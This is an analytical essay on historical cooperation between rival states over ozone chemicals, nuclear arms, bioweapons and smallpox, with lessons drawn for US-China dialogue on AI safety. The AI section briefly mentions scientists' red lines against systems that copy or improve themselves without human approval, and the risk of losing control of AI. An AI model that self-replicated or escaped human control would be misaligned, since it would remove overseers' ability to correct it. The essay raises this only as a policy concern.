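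Carbon dioxide is a much harder case. Fossil fuels and industry release around 38 billion tonnes of it a year, while CFC production peaked at one million tonnes a year. The emissions come from power stations, vehicles, steelworks and cement kilns in every country, and no small group of companies could replace fossil fuels and profit from the change. The United States also expected to pay heavily for cuts under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to limit greenhouse gases, while other countries would get much of the benefit, and the Senate never considered ratifying it.

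The trade rule is also hard to apply to fossil fuels. A customs officer can refuse a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but almost everything in a port took some fossil energy to make, so banning all of it would stop almost all trade. In 2026 the European Union began a milder version, charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods. China and India have objected to it.

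Climate talks also lack the power to adjust limits by majority. In November 2026, the annual UN conference in Antalya failed to agree on its main political decision. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) nevertheless credits such cooperation with lowering expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges. Stiell heads the UN climate body, and cheaper solar and wind power also contributed to the drop.

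The Montreal Protocol's methods have also worked for one group of greenhouse gases. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap heat. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, members agreed to phase down HFCs using the same fund and panels, and largely the same companies make the replacements. In November 2026 allAfrica counted 176 ratifications among the treaty's 198 members. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

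### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

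The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026) attributes the larger hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic, which kept the air inside cold. The hole would have been even larger if chlorine and bromine levels had been as high as in 2000.

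The exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, is now a bigger worry. The drafters assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 2.63 × (3.6 / 0.5) ≈ 19 times what a 0.5 per cent leak would have released in 2000.

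At current rates this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That date probably refers to when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels, which would explain why it is later than 2040. Ozone itself should recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

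## Pugwash and other unofficial meetings of scientists

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. No government had asked for their advice, as governments had with the ozone treaty's expert panels. Their conferences, called Pugwash after the village that hosted the first, are the best-known unofficial channel, which diplomats also call Track II. Such channels are regular talks between scientists or former officials who do not speak for their governments. The talks bind nobody, so there is no compliance to check. Participants can raise an idea with a rival before either government is willing to propose it, but scholars disagree about how often that changed policy.

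### The manifesto and the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement in London about the danger of nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It urged scientists to confer, and Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, offered to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957, among them Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist. Joseph Rotblat (2001), a physicist who helped organise the meeting, recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations under Stalin, and that preparations began soon after his death in 1953.

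Eaton was an awkward patron because he was openly friendly to Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1960 he told reporters that the next meeting would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from Communist China. The historian Carola Sachse writes that the strongest reaction came from the three American scientists on the organising committee, not from the government. They had reason to worry, because officials in Washington were unlikely to listen to people they saw as friends of Moscow.

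### How a private talk could reach a minister

The organisers invited people by name, and participants never claimed to represent a country, according to Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site. Participants also agreed to limit what they said in public about the discussions. When a dispute over one conference reached the letters page of the New York Times, Rotblat (1962) asked to set out the facts while "keeping to the agreed procedure". These rules let a Soviet general discuss a weakness in his own army, or an American suggest a concession, without committing anyone. Each government could then adopt the ideas that suited it and disown the rest.

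Brennan's *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963) describes two meetings held in England in 1962, one in Cambridge with about 50 people and one in London with about 200. Donald Brennan, an arms control specialist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, attended both. He wanted to answer the Soviet objection that inspectors would reveal where missiles were.

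His solution was to put the missiles on vehicles and delay the inspectors' reports. Suppose a launcher travels at 30 kilometres an hour, a warhead destroys it within 5 kilometres, and a report takes two hours to reach home. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres, and covering that area would take about

(60 / 5)² = 144

warheads. The inspector could count missiles without helping anyone to hit them.

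Over lunch, Brennan explained the scheme to Nikolai Talensky, a retired Soviet general, who kept the scratch paper but did not seem to understand the idea. Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme, understood it. He called it ingenious but not very important, then grinned and pocketed the sketch. Brennan did not expect Soviet negotiators to bring up the scheme in the foreseeable future. He hoped only that it would make Soviet scientists think harder about such problems.

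Officials used the meetings too. An official in the US defence secretary's office airmailed copies of a speech on preventing accidental war, and Brennan and a colleague handed them to most of the Soviet participants who read English. Brennan also recorded the kind of information an intelligence service would want. Another Westerner had guessed that Artsimovich was responsible for developing the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Brennan thought his own talk with Artsimovich gave the guess some support.

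The physicist Freeman Dyson reported in *Pugwash 1962* (1962) that everyone who attended both meetings found the smaller one more useful. The organisers decided to hold only small, specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

### Unmanned seismic stations

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections inside the Soviet Union. Two British scientists at the 1962 meetings, Edward Bullard and William Penney, suggested sealed seismic stations that would run without staff. An international authority would collect the recordings, so no foreigners would have to live in the Soviet Union. Three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement that "very few on-site inspections" would be needed with a large system of these "black boxes", according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1962).

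Three weeks after the London meeting closed, Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). He named the Pugwash conference as his source, offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power, and said that "the scientists are already in agreement". Kennedy discussed the offer with his advisers the next day and brought up Pugwash, as recorded in the White House tape *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. Few ideas from unofficial meetings can be traced so clearly to two heads of government.

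The idea then stalled in negotiations. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the scientists' suggestions interesting but asked for inspections and many more stations. By December Khrushchev was describing the plan as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the American signatories had not discussed it with responsible officials and that none of them was a seismologist.

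Kennedy also objected on technical grounds that the three sites Khrushchev offered lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so the stations could detect more events but would do little to show which were earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of them, but the two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. In his September letter, Khrushchev had refused a treaty that left underground tests unrestricted, but the Soviet Union signed one the following August.

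According to the newsletter, American negotiators had suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones before Pugwash did. The scientists' statement seems to have given Khrushchev a respectable reason to accept foreign instruments on Soviet territory, which was new. The statement also caused confusion, because each leader treated the scheme as a concession the other side's scientists had already made.

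### The Soviet change of mind on missile defence

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Such a system looks harmless, but American critics argued that it would lead both sides to build more weapons without making either safer, because a determined attacker could get past it by building more missiles.

The argument reached Moscow by several routes. Over lunch on 16 January 1964, William Foster of the US arms control agency proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost the United States at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Later that month the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made much the same case at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet diplomat, sums up his government's attitude at the time as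 "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

Another Soviet diplomat, Timerbaev (2023), recalls that his superior told him to gather all these appeals, including Foster's, others made to a deputy foreign minister, and those that Soviet scholars had heard through Pugwash. Because the Soviet foreign ministry deliberately combined official and unofficial messages, anyone trying to measure the scientists' influence has to separate them.

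A smaller group grew out of the conferences and met regularly, with the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty leading the American side. Before the group's December 1967 meeting in Moscow, officials from the State Department and the arms control agency briefed the Americans. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that nearly all the specialists on Russia thought the best result would be to get the Soviets into official talks. Washington had already proposed these talks and Moscow had not answered, but the scientists could discuss the substance in the meantime.

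The delegations talked for three days at the end of December. The Americans included Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The Soviets included Artsimovich, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov and Alexander Shchukin, a weapons scientist. Moscow agreed to official talks in mid-1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks, which opened in November 1969. By then Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

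In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to change their government's position. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change their minds. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had put the argument to the Soviet premier in person in June 1967, and that September the United States announced a missile defence of its own. The Moscow system was also expensive and easy to overwhelm.

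I think the scientists most plausibly contributed by making the American argument believable. A Soviet leader who heard from McNamara that missile defence was futile had to wonder whether the Americans wanted him to give up something useful. Artsimovich could check the physics and had no reason to mislead him.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

The Soviet state decided which citizens could travel to the conferences. At the London meeting, the head of the Soviet delegation, Alexander Topchiev, blamed his country's troubles on Western imperialism, and Brennan thought some of Topchiev's colleagues were embarrassed. Rotblat later conceded that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, though he considered most of them genuine scientists. In 1980 the US House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates used Pugwash for propaganda.

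Khrushchev valued the publicity. His letter to Eaton praised scientists for their growing influence on world opinion (Khrushchev, 1959), and that opinion put more pressure on Western governments than on his own. The Soviet participants also wanted a joint journal on arms control, but in 1962 they told the other editors that they could not publish it in Russian for free distribution at home. Soviet officials let a few trusted people hear foreign arguments but kept those arguments from the public.

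Private remarks could also be meant for a wider audience. Talensky told a working group that the Soviet Union now had many mobile missiles, which an enemy would struggle to find. Brennan noted that the claim might have little to do with the truth, and that Talensky may have made it so that people like Brennan would report it.

Most of the testimony about the meetings' influence comes from people who attended them. Pugwash (1964), the conferences' own newsletter, stated that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let both superpowers keep a small number of missiles while they disarmed. Bernard Feld, an American physicist who had been at the Cambridge meeting, recognised the idea when the Soviet foreign minister announced it. But he wrote to the New York Times that a great many Western supporters of arms control had been advocating it, so Moscow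 could have learned of it elsewhere.

*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that the scientists had influence. It covers the test ban, the 1972 treaty and Mikhail Gorbachev's policies in the 1980s. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, reports that Evangelista weighs the scientists' role against other explanations at each stage. Evangelista concludes that Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing came at least partly from such contacts, and not from new thinking in the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. Abrams had helped found the international doctors' group that the book also credits, so he was not a neutral reviewer. According to the publisher's summary, many observers consider these movements' influence negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

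The evidence doesn't fit either view well. The clearest document, Khrushchev's letter, concerns a proposal that failed. Soviet policy on missile defence did change, but the evidence that the scientists contributed is largely recollection, and Foster had made the argument to Dobrynin before Ruina and Gell-Mann presented it in Udaipur. The doubters are right that the scientists were seldom necessary. But if the scientists had no influence, it is hard to explain why Khrushchev cited them to Kennedy, or why American officials briefed Doty's group.

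### The academies' committee and the institute in Austria

In 1981, when US-Soviet relations were poor, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular talks with a Soviet academy group led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Von Hippel (2013) explains that the committee held the talks so it could advise Washington on opportunities for arms control. Von Hippel's own organization, the Federation of American Scientists, had no such duty and could work more freely with another of Velikhov's groups. Officials in Washington probably paid more attention to the committee, but scientists outside it were freer to try things the government opposed, such as the 1986 seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

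The academy committee began similar talks with Chinese scientists in 1988. Twenty years later the two sides published a glossary of about a thousand nuclear terms in English and Chinese, so that negotiators would understand the terms in the same way.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, founded near Vienna in 1972, went further by having scientists from East and West work in the same building. Its members were scientific academies and similar bodies, not governments. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, an opinion article, says that some officials feared spying but that it never became a major problem because the institute did no secret research. The Reagan administration nevertheless stopped paying for American membership in 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences kept the seat with private money.

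The institute's influence is easier to show than Pugwash's. Its researchers built a computer model of how sulphur from one country's power stations falls as acid rain on another, and European governments used it to negotiate the limits in their 1994 sulphur treaty. Acid rain was a much easier subject than missiles, since the data weren't secret and both sides could run the same model.

### Talks between AI scientists

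The closest counterpart for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the participants: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who teaches in Beijing. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | Signatories include | What they asked for |
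|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell | Registration of the most capable models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Yao | Red lines, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu | Emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, and research on independent verification |
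| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Yao | Assurances that advanced systems will stay under human control, and red lines that others can verify |

Pugwash's participants tried to influence governments mainly through private conversation. The AI scientists rely more on signed appeals, which are easier to trace but make it harder for a government to adopt an idea as its own. Some of the scientists at Pugwash also knew nuclear weapons firsthand because they had built them, whereas most signatories of the AI statements are academics, and the most capable models are inside companies.

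Singapore's government hosts a broader effort. Its 2025 conference produced a list of research priorities from more than 100 experts in 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Other groups meet more quietly. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discusses the worry, shared by the United States and China, that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Beijing appears content to publicise such contacts. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, covered a Brookings discussion on the subject in October.

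Governments benefit from tolerating these talks in much the same ways as they did in 1962. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that even official talks on AI safety would be worth having because Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials could likewise value the talks for what they would learn about American ones.

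The influence of the AI talks is harder to establish. The Venice statement asked national authorities to agree on reporting incidents to one another. Two years later the American and Chinese governments proposed their incident channel, which *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes as meant for AI incidents that threaten national security. But RAND had also recommended incident reporting, and both governments already knew the idea from nuclear hotlines. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject that unofficial groups had already discussed.

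No public document shows that officials got the idea from the scientists in either case. Some of the scientists do have access to leaders. Xi sent Yao a personal letter in June 2024, although it praised his teaching. Participants also write much of the analysis of such cooperation. Staff of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which cites the dialogues' statements among the calls for cooperation. The Soviet foreign ministry's file on missile defence became public only through a diplomat's memoir decades later, and any Chinese or American equivalent on AI is probably still secret.

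## Failed attempts, and what separated them from the successes

Looking only at successful arrangements cannot show which conditions matter, because the failures may have met the same conditions. In nearly every arrangement that worked, for example, governments owned the dangerous technology or could give orders to whoever did. But governments also controlled atomic energy in 1946, when the first attempt to manage it jointly, the Baruch Plan, collapsed without an agreement. Countries did agree to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

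### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the State Department on how to control atomic energy internationally. They thought inspections would not be enough, because uranium enrichment has both civilian and military uses and an inspector who finds a plant learns little about its owner's intentions. The consultants proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain a large lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

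President Truman had chosen the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch hardened the consultants' plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, added swift punishment for violators, and removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters. In his speech on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working.

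Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative. Under it, governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. A cable that evening from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in favour of the American approach.

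The two plans had much the same stated goal, a world without national atomic bombs, but put the steps in opposite orders. Baruch wanted uranium deposits surveyed early, while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before any system of control existed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. "We are in effect asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately," he wrote.

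Suppose that revealing its deposits and plants would cost the Soviet Union 2, and that American disarmament would be worth 5 to it. If the Americans finish the process with probability p, agreeing is worth

5p − 2,

so Moscow should agree only if it thinks p is at least 0.4. Under the Soviet order the Americans take the risk. If giving up their bombs costs them 6 and a Soviet Union without bombs is worth 8, they need p to be at least 0.75. Neither government trusted the other that much.

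Rivals can often reduce this risk by exchanging things in small steps, so that neither has much to lose at any point. Vannevar Bush, the US government's wartime head of scientific research, had suggested an exchange in stages in November 1945, starting with basic science and ending with the bombs. But some of what the two sides had to exchange could not be divided into small steps. The United States could have scrapped its bombs one at a time, but once the Soviet Union had revealed where its uranium mines were, it could not have made that information secret again. The Americans would also still have known how to build a bomb after disarming, so they could have rearmed much faster than the Soviets.

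Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch replied, in effect, that there would be no time for debate. He estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized an international plant on its soil might need only twelve months. His plan would have put such plants in several countries, so it depended on very fast detection.

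At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention amounted to a refusal, and the plan failed within weeks. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, Moscow objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

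A better order of steps probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for it to fail. By mid-1946 American officials had largely given up on agreement, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

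The proposal also falls outside the usual meaning of joint management, because it asked the Soviet Union not to build a weapon that the Americans already knew how to make. In 1947 Moscow offered a different scheme, which the other governments rejected. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought this scheme very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both superpowers supported that treaty two decades later, but by then they had large arsenals and its inspections fell mainly on other countries.

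### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons. His advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that cheap weapons of mass killing would mostly help weaker states. The United States therefore cared less than usual about verification when it negotiated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints. In the final text, complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

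The convention allows members to keep germs and toxins for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes, in suitable types and quantities. A laboratory's compliance therefore depends largely on what its scientists intend. *Dual-Use Threats* (Harris, 2019) gives the example of researchers in Australia who accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus while looking for a way to control mice with contraceptives. Their published work also suggested how someone might make other viruses deadlier.

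In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an agency that secretly developed weapons while openly making vaccines and medicines. The whole Soviet weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later suggested that the FBI had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information through double agents.

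The best clue that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention came from an accident. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused them of a violation in 1980, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, among others, thought the meat story plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. The team reported in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

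Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Soviet officials had removed or hidden much of the equipment, but the visitors still saw chambers suited to testing germs as aerosols. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with visits to military sites to follow.

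The agreement lasted only a few years. Western teams visited several more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The Russians used what they saw to accuse the Americans of keeping production capacity for war, and American drug companies became warier of inspections. The two sides could not agree on terms for military laboratories, and the visits stopped. The most suspicious Russian sites, including the one in Yekaterinburg, never opened to Western teams. A separate effort to add inspections to the convention ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

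### Smallpox

The same two governments worked together against smallpox during these years. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States paid for the campaign in west and central Africa, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the worldwide effort from 1966. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

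American and Soviet medical scientists already knew each other. In 1959 Mikhail Chumakov had tested Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine, developed in the United States, on more than ten million Soviet citizens. Smallpox threatened both countries as long as it survived anywhere, and a traveller returning from India started an outbreak in Moscow around the end of 1959. The smallpox vaccine dated back to the eighteenth century, so sharing it revealed nothing secret. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine samples from donors.

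Progress was also easy to check. Nearly everyone with smallpox develops a visible rash, and no animal carries the virus, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. Some governments hid outbreaks to protect trade or their reputations, as Somalia did in 1976, but the disease kept spreading, which exposed the cover-ups.

The Soviet military meanwhile developed smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that the weapon used a strain Soviet doctors had brought back from India while helping to fight an outbreak. His account is hard to check, and he had some incentive to dramatise it. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in the Soviet port of Aralsk and three died, possibly after a weapons test on a nearby island. Moscow did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization.

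The two governments' success with smallpox did not depend on trusting each other more about diseases, because the eradication campaign did not require the military laboratories to stop work or admit outsiders.

### How slow detection undermines an agreement

A simple model shows why the sixteen years between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection mattered. In each round, two rivals each choose whether to keep an agreement or cheat. A state gets R when both keep the agreement, T when only it cheats, and P when both cheat, where T > R > P. Each state values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and δ is smaller if the state is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last.

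Suppose that a state cheats and its rival notices only after k rounds, then stops cooperating for good. The cheat collects T for k rounds and P after that. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth

[T(1 − δᵏ) + P × δᵏ] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5, so a payoff k rounds from now must count for at least half as much as the same payoff today.

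| Rounds before the rival notices | Smallest δ that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.96 |

If each round lasts a year, the biological convention could hold only if the Soviet government discounted the future by no more than about 4 per cent a year. Few governments are that patient. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests within days, so the 1963 treaty could survive between much less patient governments.

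Detection helps only if the other side responds. Nixon had renounced biological weapons because he judged them not worth having, and the United States did not resume making them when, in 1980, it accused the Soviet Union of cheating. That kept P, the cheat's payoff after exposure, high. If P is 2.5 instead of 1, the right side of the condition rises to 0.8, and four rounds of delay require a δ of at least 0.95.

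The model assumes that the rival never mistakes lawful behavior for a violation. American analysts made that mistake for years with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and if Washington had ended cooperation over every apparent breach, it would have destroyed the treaty over lawful explosions. The model also assumes that the rounds continue. A state that could win a war before anyone noticed its cheating would not be deterred by later punishment, which is why Baruch worried about his twelve months.

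### Two properties of the technology

The technology itself caused part of the delay in the biological case. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties largely determine how hard a weapon is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where they put it, and how quickly someone could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

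If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see more to catch a violation. If the technology is widespread, inspections will also reveal things unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear plants | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: cyber weapons, modern satellites |

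Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which moved between categories over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space flights. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

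Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies relied on satellites for much more than watching missiles. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

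The theory fits those two cases well, but it fits chemical and biological weapons less well. Vaynman and Volpe score both as hard to tell from civilian products, rarely used by armies, and common in the economy. Yet they put chemical weapons among the technologies that states can control with intrusive inspections, and biological weapons after 1953 in the dead zone. The outcomes do differ. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the 1993 chemical treaty has an inspection body that can investigate any member, although Syria still used chemical weapons after joining.

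A likelier reason for the difference is quantity. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and inspectors can count the ingredients a factory uses to make it. Nuclear inspectors have the same advantage. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* explains that the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount leaving it, so a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted some. But germs multiply, so a laboratory can destroy its whole stock the night before a visit and grow another from one vial.

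The theory also cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Nuclear technology had as few uses in 1946 as in 1968, when governments accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its military and civilian uses were as hard to tell apart. The politics had changed. Vaynman and Volpe accept this in principle, because they claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. Their theory concerns limits on weapons, so it does not cover crisis lines, joint spaceflight or exchanges of safety devices.

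States can sometimes avoid both problems by restricting how a technology is used rather than the technology itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which victims would notice, but did not ban their production. The weakness of such a rule is that violations are discovered only after they have done damage.

### Six conditions

The history suggests six conditions that might separate success from failure: both governments accept that the technology can harm them; cooperation, including any inspection, gives away little of value; each side can detect cheating before the cheater benefits; experts on the two sides already know each other; the state can enforce the arrangement on whoever owns the technology; and the arrangement is protected from the rivals' other disputes.

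A dash in the table means that the arrangement set no limits, so there was nothing to cheat on. The experts column describes the start of each case.

| Case | Outcome | Shared harm | Little given away | Timely detection | Expert ties | Owners bound | Insulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet crisis lines and accident reports | Lasted | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
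| US-China naval contacts | Repeatedly broken off | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Describing locks to Moscow, 1962 | Done, effect unproven | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Locks for China | Refused | Partly | No | – | Partly | Yes | No |
| Locks for Pakistan | Refused | Yes | No | – | No | Yes | Partly |
| Warhead safety with Russia | Lasted to 2007 | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Partly |
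| Reactor peer review | Lasted | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Flew, then lapsed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| International Space Station | Lasted | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on underground tests, 1958 to 1963 | Failed | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Kept, ratified late | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
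| Montreal Protocol | Succeeded | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pugwash | Lasted, influence disputed | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | Yes |
| Smallpox eradication | Succeeded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | Failed | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed, secretly broken | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Anti-satellite talks | Failed | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

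Giving little away is the condition most likely to be necessary. All six cases that score "no" on it failed, and none of the others failed outright. The condition is a matter of degree, though, since the work on Russian warheads went ahead with limits on what each side shared.

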